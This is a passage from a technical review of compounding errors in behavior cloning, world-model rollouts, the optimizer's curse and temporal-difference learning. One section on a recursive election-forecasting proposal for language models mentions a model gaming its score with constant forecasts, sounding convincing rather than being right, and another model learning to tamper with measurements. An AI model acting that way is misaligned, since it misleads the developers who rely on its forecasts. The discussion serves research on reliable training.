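*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that roboticists already used. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot executes several of them before observing again.

Executing actions in chunks may limit compounding errors, even though the robot cannot correct anything during a chunk, because a clone's corrections may be what makes its errors grow. The actions in a chunk are already fixed, so the clone cannot respond badly to a small deviation, and a system that is stable in open loop shrinks it. As a simplified example, suppose that each time the clone looks, its response makes the deviation five times larger, and the system then shrinks it by 10% a step. Chunks of 16 steps are enough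 to make the deviation smaller overall. If each response made it ten times larger, 22 steps would be enough. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which each response enlarges the deviation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks of actions, the total squared error over a run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The system must be stable in open loop, and the policy must stabilise some model of the system, even an incorrect one. The robot must also execute the chunk, since predicting many actions but looking again after the first does not give the same protection.

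Many robot arms nearly meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. If the commanded position is slightly wrong, the hand ends up slightly out of place, but the error doesn't grow.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which an arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained an expert network, recorded it acting deterministically with full information about the state, and trained clones on 50 or 100 of its successful runs. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions greatly improved the clones' success rate, up to a point, while the number of actions they predicted mattered less.

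### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Noise injection is the remedy for compounding errors in systems that are unstable in open loop. While the expert demonstrates, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action before the robot executes it. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the learner sees how the expert recovers from the disturbances without learning to copy them.

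Adding random noise to the actions is a less wasteful way to explore than it might seem, because a clone's errors also enter the system through its actions. The noise therefore pushes the state in the same directions as the clone's mistakes will, and it yields the most data in the directions where the system amplifies errors most.

Some of the recordings should be free of noise. Zhang and colleagues show why, using the example of an expert that moves the state to exactly zero and keeps it there. In a system with many dimensions, noisy runs almost always land at some distance from zero. A clone that behaves wrongly only very close to zero can therefore fit all the noisy runs perfectly, but a single clean run would reveal the mistake.

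When half the runs are clean and half are noisy, the bound on the squared error is proportional to H/σ² times the training error, where σ is the size of the noise. More noise therefore tightens the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the policies and the system are. The expert's closed loop must also be stable.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two simulated bodies by cloning networks trained with reinforcement learning. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning with enough noise clearly beat ordinary cloning and did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that shapes the noise to match the learner's errors. DAgger and DART collected recordings in five rounds and retrained the policy after each, while noise injection collected them all at once. The most useful noise was large, about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1. Performance collapsed when the recordings kept the noisy actions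 instead of the intended ones.

In Humanoid, where a simulated person can fall over, noise injection reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART could do worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by the early policies in DAgger and to overly aggressive noise in DART. Too much noise also makes the expert itself fall, so they used less than in HalfCheetah and set the upper limit at the point where falls had cut the recorded data by about a fifth.

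Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since the runner has no low-level controller to make it stable in open loop.

### Stability or memory?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunking helps mainly because human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while robot policies often see only the last one or two camera frames. Suppose a person pauses for ten steps to line up a part before inserting it. A policy that sees two frames cannot tell whether the pause has just begun or should already be over, so if it chooses a new action at every step, it may wait far too long. If it starts a long enough chunk just before the pause, it can reproduce the whole pause and move on.

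Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrators with Markovian experts, whose choices depend only on the current state, on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear, and doing four kitchen chores. Each policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. Policies trained on human recordings did best when they executed several actions before taking a new observation, while those trained on Markovian experts did best when they took a new observation after every action.

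People differ from scripted experts in more than memory, so the most informative comparison is between versions of the scripted expert. Zeng and colleagues added hidden plans, delays of up to 16 steps and a varying number of alignment movements to the script for the table-leg task. Executing several actions at a time then worked best again.

They also tested compounding errors directly on this task. In a variant of DAgger, a person marked when a failed run went wrong, and the scripted expert took over from that point. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections to the original 200 recordings. If chunking mainly protected against compounding errors, the corrections should have helped most when the policy took new observations often, and the best chunk length should have fallen. It fell slightly with the Markovian expert and not noticeably with the other. However, the other expert's corrections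 contained the same unexplained pauses as its original recordings, so they could not have removed the memory problem even where they reduced compounding.

With only 100 recordings, even the policy that copied the Markovian expert did best with chunks of four actions. This advantage disappeared with 200 or more recordings.

If short memory is the problem, a longer memory should make chunking unnecessary. For the table leg, with 200 human recordings, the best chunk length fell from six actions to one or two when the policy was given 16 or 20 frames instead of 2. With 1,000 recordings of the altered script, the best long-memory policies succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Each was tested on 500 runs, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

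Zeng and colleagues also trained a pair of real robot arms to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle and to slide a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Slip, 2 actions per look | Slip, 4 actions | Slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
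| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With so few trials, the best eight-frame policy is not clearly better than the best two-frame policy on either task. The evidence is more convincing that the better number of actions per look depends on the number of frames. On both tasks, policies with two frames did better taking eight actions per look than two, while policies with eight frames did better taking two.

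The two accounts conflict most directly over Tool Hang. Chunking helped there even though the expert was Markovian and the clone could see the full state, so memory cannot easily explain the result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues had too little data, or that keeping only the expert's successful runs made its behaviour depend on the past. The first explanation fits their own finding with 100 recordings. The second is less convincing, because if each action is a fixed function of a fully visible state, discarding failed runs does not change that function.

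Tool Hang therefore shows that chunking can help even when there is no memory problem, but it doesn't show how much of chunking's benefit on human recordings comes from stability. Zeng and colleagues' experiments show that memory can matter more once there is a moderate amount of data, although they compared the two causes directly on only one task. Their long-memory results fit both explanations, because a policy that sees its own recent past can work out what the demonstrator was doing and can also learn how the system responds to its actions, which is one of the ways around Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem.

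Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separated the effect of chunking, or committing to a sequence of actions, from the effect of using old observations. Their delayed policy makes a new decision at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for a policy that used the current observation. Committing to a sequence was therefore unnecessary on these tasks. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation can help because the robot had drifted less by then, and because human actions often depend on slightly earlier events.

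On Tool Hang, the delayed policy reached 51.6%, compared with 75.2% for chunking. When the policy picked its delay at random for each step, it reached 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking also works like averaging over several predictors, each using an observation of a different age.

Their results suggest that memory isn't the main reason chunking helps, at least on Libero. Chunking helped about as much on tasks where the demonstrators' actions showed little dependence on the past as on tasks where they showed more. But they measured this dependence indirectly, by how much better old observations predicted the recorded actions than current ones did. Libero also has only 50 recordings per task, and Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors still mattered with 100.

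The stability account also has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that the robot's surroundings shrink errors everywhere. Goyal (2026) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* by slightly changing one action in twelve simulated tasks and tracking the deviation, usually for 24 steps. In most states, the deviation showed no clear trend. In the others, it grew more often than it shrank, and giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely reversed the growth. However, most of the growth came early, and the constant C in the definition of stability allows a temporary increase. The systems might still be stable over longer periods, but a chunk would then have to last until the deviation had begun to shrink.

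## Learned models run on their own outputs

A world model usually learns from records of single steps, each containing a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. Training adjusts the model to predict the recorded next state as closely as possible. Its inputs during training are therefore all recorded states, but from the second step of a rollout on, its input is the state it predicted at the previous step.

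*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses a simple game called Shooter to show how badly a model can fail when it runs on its own outputs. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so it cannot determine which way a bullseye is moving when it is in the middle. It can predict everything else perfectly, and an agent could still score by hitting the rest of the target.

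Even the model with the lowest possible one-step error fails here. It puts some bullseye pixels in the wrong place, which produces an image the game would never generate. The training data has no examples of what follows such an image, so the next prediction contains more errors. After a few steps the targets tend to vanish, and the forecast is useless for planning. Cloned policies face the same kind of distribution shift, but here it happens inside the forecast, before the agent acts.

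### From one-step error to lost reward

Asadi and colleagues proved that the bound on rollout error from the first section also holds when outcomes are random. They measure errors, including the largest one-step error e, by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true probability distributions. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound uses K instead of L, where K is the smaller of the model's stretching factor and the real environment's.

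Either factor works because the error at step n can be split in two ways. The first uses what the model would predict from the true state at step n − 1, so the model's dynamics stretch the earlier error. The second uses what the real environment would do from the predicted state at that step, so the real dynamics stretch it. The second split requires the model to be accurate in states that may occur only in its own predictions, and in Shooter it was not accurate in such states.

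The bound can be very loose. Asadi and colleagues give a stretching factor of 2 for a textbook grid world, because two neighbouring squares can lead to positions two squares apart when a wall blocks one of the moves. Over ten steps, the bound is 1,023 times the one-step error, although the grid is only a few squares across.

For planning, the error in predicted reward matters more than the error in the state. Reinforcement learning usually measures long-run reward by value, the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step, so 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, serves as an effective horizon. If moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most c, Asadi and colleagues' bound on the error in value is

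γce/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

provided γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and e = 0.01, it comes to about 9 when K is 0.9 and 99 when K is 1. When K is 1.1, errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and there is no finite bound.

For environments with a list of separate states, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its assumptions:

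- The model and the environment share the same states, actions and discount factor, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- In every state and under every policy, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, adding up the differences over all possible next states.
- The model's expected reward for a step is off by at most ε_R.

If the same policy runs in the model and in the environment, the two values then differ by at most

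ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

A reward error contributes at most ε_R at each of the effective 1/(1 − γ) steps. A transition error can contribute more because it sends up to ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states, where all the remaining reward, up to 1/(1 − γ), can be lost. Since this can happen at every step, the bound is quadratic in the effective horizon, much as Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning is quadratic in H.

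Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the damage. The usual proof lets the model misplace a new share of the total probability at every step, including probability it has already misplaced, and the sum can soon exceed 100%. They instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps, and obtain the exact worst case:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

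The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and no reward error. The largest possible value is 100, so a bound above 100 gives no information.

| Transition error ε_T | Original lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Two states are enough to reach the worst case. The agent actually stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a probability of ε_T/2 at each step that it will move to a state with no reward and no exit. With ε_T = 0.02, that probability is 1%. Discounting already implies the same chance of ending at each step, so the model predicts only about half the true value. The exact bound is lower for large errors, but a tiny error repeated over a long horizon can still make a reward forecast badly wrong.

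An agent that plans by finding the best policy in its model may overrate that policy and underrate the truly best one, so its loss can be up to twice the bound.

The lemma's assumptions are strong for a learned model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that measures the model's error only on the states the data came from and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The bound still grows quadratically with the effective horizon, which the survey gives as the reason some methods keep rollouts below ten steps. The lemma also ignores how far a predicted state is from the true one. A model that places every object a millimetre too far left has an ε_T of 2, the maximum, so the Lipschitz bound is more informative for continuous states.

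### Errors that level off

All these results are upper limits. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra measured how errors compounded in the small neural-network models that roboticists used in 2022. Their main test system had a state of three numbers. At each step, a matrix multiplied the state, and a random action and a little noise changed it further. The matrix had the same number, called the pole, all along its diagonal and random numbers above the diagonal. The system is stable if the pole's magnitude is below 1.

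In the stable systems, the error rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. The error became much worse as the pole approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. Once the pole was below about 0.25, making the system more stable had little further effect. Extra noise raised the error without making it grow faster, as did increasing the state from 3 numbers to 81 with the size of the matrix held fixed.

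An error that has stopped growing can still be large. On this system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network, partly because each run drew new random values for how actions affected the state, which the network could not learn. When Lambert and colleagues removed the actions, the error fell by a factor of about 100. Much of the error in the stable systems therefore came from missing information rather than from feeding predictions back into the model. They also note that on most of their simulated tasks, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

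Lambert and colleagues also tested models on a simulated arm, a pole on a cart and a simulated quadrotor, and on recordings from a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking four-legged robot. No type of model was consistently the most accurate, and they conclude that the system's dynamics often matter more than the choice of model. On the real quadrotor, forecasts were clearly better when each step covered a longer time, even though the same number of steps then reached further ahead.

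This fits the recursion, because the dynamics largely determine how much a good model stretches errors. But L can mislead, because it measures the most an error can grow in one step, while stability describes the long run. Take a system with two numbers, where the next p is 0.5p + q and the next q is 0.5q. An error in q carries into the next p, so the total error can grow at first before it fades, and L is about 1.21. Over fifty steps, the bound is about 59,000 times the one-step error, but the real error can never exceed about 5.3 times that one-step error.

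Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a similar mismatch in models of networks, where each node's next state depends on its neighbours. Their theoretical amplification factor was 225 for a fully connected network and 8.7 for a simple chain. Yet after 32 steps, the fully connected network had the lowest typical error of the seven network shapes they tested, and the chain had the highest. The rollouts that diverged were on networks with factors between 16 and 24. A bound of this kind can guarantee that a rollout is safe, but a large value is weak evidence that it will fail.

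### Training on the model's own outputs

The bound depends on the one-step error, the stretching factor and the number of times a prediction goes back into the model. Hallucinated Replay, a method Talvitie proposed in 2014, mainly affects the stretching factor. It runs the model and the environment side by side, and trains the model to predict the environment's real next state from the model's own predicted state. The model thus learns to return to the true path after its own mistakes.

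In Shooter, a model trained for accuracy over several steps still misplaces the bullseyes as often as before when it starts from a real image. But it keeps the targets in place when given one of its own faulty images, so the forecast stays useful. The idea resembles DAgger, which Talvitie's 2017 algorithm builds on directly. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell used a similar method in 2015 to improve long-range predictions of time series.

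Talvitie proves that the error on these self-generated inputs bounds the error in predicted value more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the actions in the rollout do not depend on the state. In a random environment, the training examples can be misleading. Suppose the environment tosses a coin once and leaves it where it lands, and the model simulates its own toss. If the real coin lands heads and the simulated one lands tails, the training example has tails as its input and heads as its target. Over many such examples, the model learns that a coin lying on the table changes sides at random, and a perfect model would appear faulty. The same problem arises in a deterministic environment if the agent picks actions at random separately for the model and the environment.

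*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) avoids this problem by testing a latent world model on a deterministic system. The model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, predicts forward in that compressed form, and uses a decoder to turn the results back into observations. The decoder normally trains only on compressed states at most one step away from a real observation. Shah and Shrestha also ran the model forward for 128 steps during training and penalised the decoder's errors along the way.

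On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, a model trained on its own outputs kept its forecast error below a set threshold for 6.97 time units, compared with 3.87 for a baseline version with the same number of parameters. Chaos alone would enlarge a small error by only about 35% on average over 6.97 units, so most of the forecast error probably came from the model. A model without compression that also trained on its own outputs reached 7.00 units, which suggests that, on this one system, the training method mattered more than the architecture. In preliminary tests on two control tasks, most of the advantage disappeared when both versions received the same number of training updates.

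### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can also keep the same model but feed its predictions back into it fewer times. In *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, simulates k steps from each with its current policy, and improves the policy on the simulated data. Because these simulated rollouts can start anywhere along a real run, each can last only one step even when the task lasts 1,000.

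The best k depends on two errors. Let ε_m be the model's one-step error under the current policy, measured as the share of probability it puts in the wrong place. Let ε_π be the largest difference, on the same measure, between the current policy and the older one that visited the stored states. With r as the largest possible reward, Janner and colleagues' bound on how far the true value can fall short of the simulated value simplifies to

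(2r/(1 − γ)) × (γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m).

Longer rollouts reduce the error from starting in states that an older policy reached, but they add model error at each step. Going from k to k + 1 steps tightens the bound if γᵏε_π is larger than the model error ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, for example, a model error of 0.09 makes 11 steps the best length. If the model error is above 0.1, the best length is zero, which means the agent should not use the model.

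Janner and colleagues' first version of the bound always gave zero as the best number of model steps. It assumed that the agent knew the model's error only on the older policy's data, and it allowed that error to increase by up to 2ε_π under the new policy. Each extra step then adds ε_m + 2ε_π of error and removes at most ε_π, so the bound never favours taking one. To check whether the allowance was realistic, they trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved apart, but more slowly when the model had more data. The theoretical case for using a model at all therefore depends on this measurement of how well models generalise.

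In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from gradually increasing the rollout length k from 1 to 15. Single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a leading method without a model reached in 3 million.

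Short rollouts give the agent little information about the distant future, so Janner and colleagues use a learned estimate of future reward. The agent trains this estimate partly on its own estimates for later states. This method, called bootstrapping, gives errors another way to spread.

### Predicting several steps at once

A model can also skip the intermediate states. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) describes an early version that takes the current state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state after the last one. The model never takes its own predictions as input, so it can't amplify errors in them. However, learning is harder because the outcome depends on the whole sequence of actions, and even with only two possible actions there are 1,024 sequences of ten.

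*Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts all the states in a span in a single pass. The paper proves that changing one predicted state leaves the later ones in the span unchanged, because the model never reads its own outputs within a span. In an ordinary rollout, the change passes through every later step. Errors in the model's internal representations can still affect later predictions.

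They compared their model with LeWM, a latent world model that predicts one step at a time. On Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, the new model's average squared error over the first 15 steps was 0.095, against 0.185 for LeWM. But it was already more accurate over the first five steps, with an error of 0.019 against 0.031. From the five-step average to the 15-step average, error grew about fivefold for the new model and sixfold for LeWM. On a navigation task called TwoRoom, the new model's error was lower than LeWM's throughout but grew by a larger factor. Its advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come largely from better short-range predictions, and less from slower compounding.

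Economists call these two approaches iterated and direct forecasting. To forecast inflation a year ahead from monthly data, an iterated method applies a one-month model twelve times, while a direct method fits a separate model to pairs of months a year apart. In theory, iterated forecasts make better use of the data if the one-month model has the right form, and direct forecasts are more robust if it does not.

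Suppose each month's value is 0.9 times the previous month's plus noise, so the yearly factor is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. One can estimate the monthly factor and raise it to the twelfth power, or estimate the yearly factor directly. With plenty of data, both estimates are right on average, but the direct one has a standard error about 60% larger. This is because each pair of values a year apart includes twelve months of noise instead of one.

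Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared direct forecasts with iterated ones, which feed predictions back into the model, on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts usually did better, especially when the model could use many past months of data, and their advantage increased with the horizon. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, likewise found that iterated forecasts do better when data are scarce and horizons are long, but that direct ones may do better when the model misrepresents the dynamics.

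Marcellino and colleagues used linear models with few parameters and a few hundred months of data. A world model for robots may have millions of recorded frames and still misrepresent contact, friction or objects outside the camera's view, so direct prediction is more likely to help in robotics.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. A fine model predicts a fraction of a second ahead. A coarse model takes a compressed summary of a longer sequence of actions and predicts the state at the end. The agent uses the coarse model to choose a series of intermediate states leading to the goal, then uses the fine model to work out how to reach the first one. It plans again as new observations arrive.

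On recordings of real robot arms, the fine model took up to 16 consecutive predictions to reach two seconds ahead, while the coarse model took one. The fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead but less accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. A single coarse prediction is less precise than a fine one, but the errors from repeated fine predictions add up and eventually exceed the coarse model's error.

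The hierarchy also helped with planning, mainly for distant goals. On Push-T, success rose from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away. Better predictions could explain these gains, but so could the smaller number of plans to search, since the planner had fewer decisions to make. In mazes of medium difficulty, the fine model alone succeeded in 84% of trials and the hierarchy in 95%. When the coarse model received the full list of actions instead of a compressed summary, success fell to 52%, so part of the gain depended on how the planner represented its actions and not only on making fewer predictions.

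### When the more accurate model plans worse

Developers often judge a world model by its one-step error, which is easy to measure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026) reports a case where this works for near goals but fails for far ones. In the task, TwoRoom, a point has to move around two rooms joined by a door. While trying to reproduce the published results for LeWM, Singh compared three trained versions of it: Singh's own early version, which had data-processing mistakes, the original developers' release, and a corrected one.

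In the table, a one-step error of 1 equals the error from predicting that nothing moves. Near goals were positions that a recorded run had reached after 25 steps, and far goals were positions reached after 100. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
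| Developers' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate, an early model, did by far the best on far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the other two finished farther from the goal on average than an agent acting at random, because they tended to travel too far. Extra time helped the early model much more than the other two.

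Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to very large movements, but did not test this. Memory could also explain the result, since the early model received one past frame and the other two received three. Compounding is not an obvious explanation, because each plan covered only five predictions of five steps each, so the agent never ran the model all the way to a far goal. It had to choose a 25-step plan that seemed to bring it closer, and the planner's measure of "closer" can be wrong even when the model predicts those 25 steps well.

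The differences for near goals could also be due to chance, since none of those Singh tested was statistically significant. The reversal for far goals was much clearer, but it comes from one task and one training run per model. Another of Singh's results gives reason for caution about single runs. In a carefully matched experiment on the early model, the planner reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room, but this gap disappeared with the corrected model.

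## Optimising against an imperfect model

A model's average error covers every plan the agent might consider, but the agent acts on only one, usually the one with the best forecast. That plan may have the best forecast because it is good, or because the model overestimated it. Choosing the plan with the best forecast therefore favours plans the model overestimates, even when its errors cancel out across all plans.

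Suppose three plans are each worth 100, and each forecast is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal chance. Each forecast is then right on average. The highest forecast is 110 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 107.5. An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast does no worse than if it had picked another, since every plan yields 100, but on average it expects 7.5 more than it receives.

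Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options each have a true value of 0, and the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average rises to 1.54 with ten options, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand.

The effect weakens when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's simulation results for three options with equal gaps between their true values. When the gap is as large as the typical error, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, and the outcome still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When the gap is twice as large, the agent picks the best option 92% of the time and the average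 shortfall is 0.21.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain type are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One plan has a forecast of 120 with a typical error of 20, and another has a forecast of 112 with a typical error of 5. If plan values and forecast errors are normally distributed, the adjustment keeps a share 10²/(10² + error²) of each forecast's distance from 100. The first forecast keeps 20% of its distance and falls to 104, while the second keeps 80% and falls to 109.6. The agent should therefore pick the second plan, even though its original forecast was lower. If all forecasts were equally uncertain, the adjustment would correct the agent's expectations without changing its choice.

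An agent may not know in advance how much the plans differ in quality. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which can estimate this from the whole set of forecasts. If the forecasts are no more spread out than their errors alone would make them, the plans are probably about equally good.

### How a planner exploits its model

A world model's errors are not independent, which can make plan selection worse. For example, a robot's map of a building might be correct except for one doorway that doesn't exist. A robot wandering at random would rarely run into the mistake, so the map would score well on average. But a planner looking for the shortest route will use the doorway whenever it seems to save distance. If the map instead left out a real doorway, the planner would only take a detour, and it would predict that detour correctly.

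Researchers call this model exploitation. It is one reason the simulation lemma in the previous section requires a model to be accurate under every policy. A model can be accurate on all the recorded runs and still be wrong about the plans a search selects.

A longer horizon gives the search larger errors to choose from. If each predicted reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast total for a 100-step plan has a typical error of 10. By the figures above, the highest-scoring of a thousand equally good plans would then be overrated by about 32. The errors don't make each other worse, and they cancel on average across plans, but choosing the plan with the highest forecast produces a consistent overestimate. Real plans share many steps, so their errors are less independent and this kind of overestimate is smaller. But a plan can also repeat one favourable error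 at every step. If a model overrates the reward of an action by 1, it overrates a plan made of 100 such actions by 100.

A robot that can act will soon discover that the false doorway is a wall, because its plan takes it there. It may never discover the missing doorway, just as the vending agent never learns about demand for a drink it doesn't stock. Acting therefore tends to correct optimistic errors but leave pessimistic ones in place. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, removes this correction. The policy can exploit a flaw in the model throughout training, and the flaw is exposed only when the policy acts in the real environment.

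### Learning from one's own later estimates

An agent that bootstraps trains its estimate of future reward on its own later estimates. The basic method is temporal-difference learning, which applies the following update after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received in moving to it, γ is the discount factor and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets, called the temporal-difference error, measures how far V(s) was from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

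*Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal by Arun at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this update to election forecasts. There are no rewards before the result and no discounting, so r is 0 and γ is 1. If a language model gives a candidate a 60% chance in August and 70% in September, an update with α = 0.1 moves the August estimate to 61%. The September forecast moves towards the October one, and the October forecast moves towards the result in November.

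Arun's proposal is meant for a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon after answering. If developers ask such a model in August who will win, and grade the answer immediately, the model has a reason to sound convincing but no reason to be right. Under the proposal, the model instead predicts what it will say a month later, so developers can score each answer within a month.

The scheme is sound only if developers score the last forecast against the actual result. Otherwise, the model could output 90% every month and never show an error, whoever won. Developers don't score the August and September forecasts directly against the result, so those forecasts depend on the October forecast being right.

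Even with a real final score, small errors can build up. Suppose each forecast is 2 percentage points higher than it should be, given the model's next forecast. The October forecast is then 2 points too high, September's is 4 and August's is 6, yet each monthly comparison shows an error of only 2. Arun expects training to remove such a bias because every comparison penalises it. In his example, the bias grows linearly when the score is based on squared error and exponentially when it is based on the logarithm of the probability.

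Arun presents no experiments and lists several ways the scheme could fail. A published forecast might influence the vote and make itself come true. The final measurement might also be a poor stand-in for what developers want to know. For example, developers might ask which technique best detects misaligned AI models but score the answer on purpose-built test models, and the winning technique could fail on real ones. Arun also warns that forecasts would become much less reliable if developers trained another model to obtain favourable forecasts, because that model could learn to tamper with the measurements.

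### Overestimates that travel backwards

Many agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action and train it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. Taking the maximum makes every update subject to the optimiser's curse. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance, the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average.

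The update passes this overestimate back to the previous state. If the estimates there have new errors of the same size, taking the maximum again adds another 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the overestimate is about 32 after a hundred states and approaches 50 as the chain gets longer. Without discounting, it grows by 0.5 per state with no limit. The calculation has the same form as the bound for rollouts in the first section, with γ in place of L, but the errors travel backwards from the end of the task.

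Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy value estimates. It chooses the action with one set of estimates and scores it with another, so an error that makes an action look best doesn't automatically raise its score as well. Ordinary fitting errors can still spread from the estimates for later states to those for earlier ones.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this build-up in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a simple task called combination-lock. The lock is a line of states, each with two possible actions. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the agent has to memorise every correct action. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true value of each state is minus the number of steps left.

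One experiment compared ordinary one-step updates with 64-step updates, which add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both methods used double Q-learning. On the longest lock, with 4,096 states, the value of reaching the end passes back through about 4,000 one-step updates to reach the first state, but only about 64 of the longer ones.

Success fell faster with one-step updates as the locks got longer. The two methods had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. The election example shows the same pattern, with an error of 2 points in each comparison and 6 points in the earliest forecast. A developer who monitors only the temporal-difference error could miss the problem. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or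 not at all.

The recordings may have given the 64-step method an extra advantage. Half of its training segments were 64 wrong actions in a row, so it learned to value a wrong action as if 63 more would follow. At the first state, the correct action is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, but in these data the difference is 64, which makes the correct action easier to identify. The gap in success rates may therefore overstate the effect of accumulated errors. The comparison with the true values is better evidence because it measures those errors directly.

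Park and colleagues then used simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were to arrange eight cubes, solve two versions of a button puzzle called Lights Out, and steer a humanoid through a giant maze. To isolate the effect of long horizons, they gave the agents exact states instead of camera images and removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

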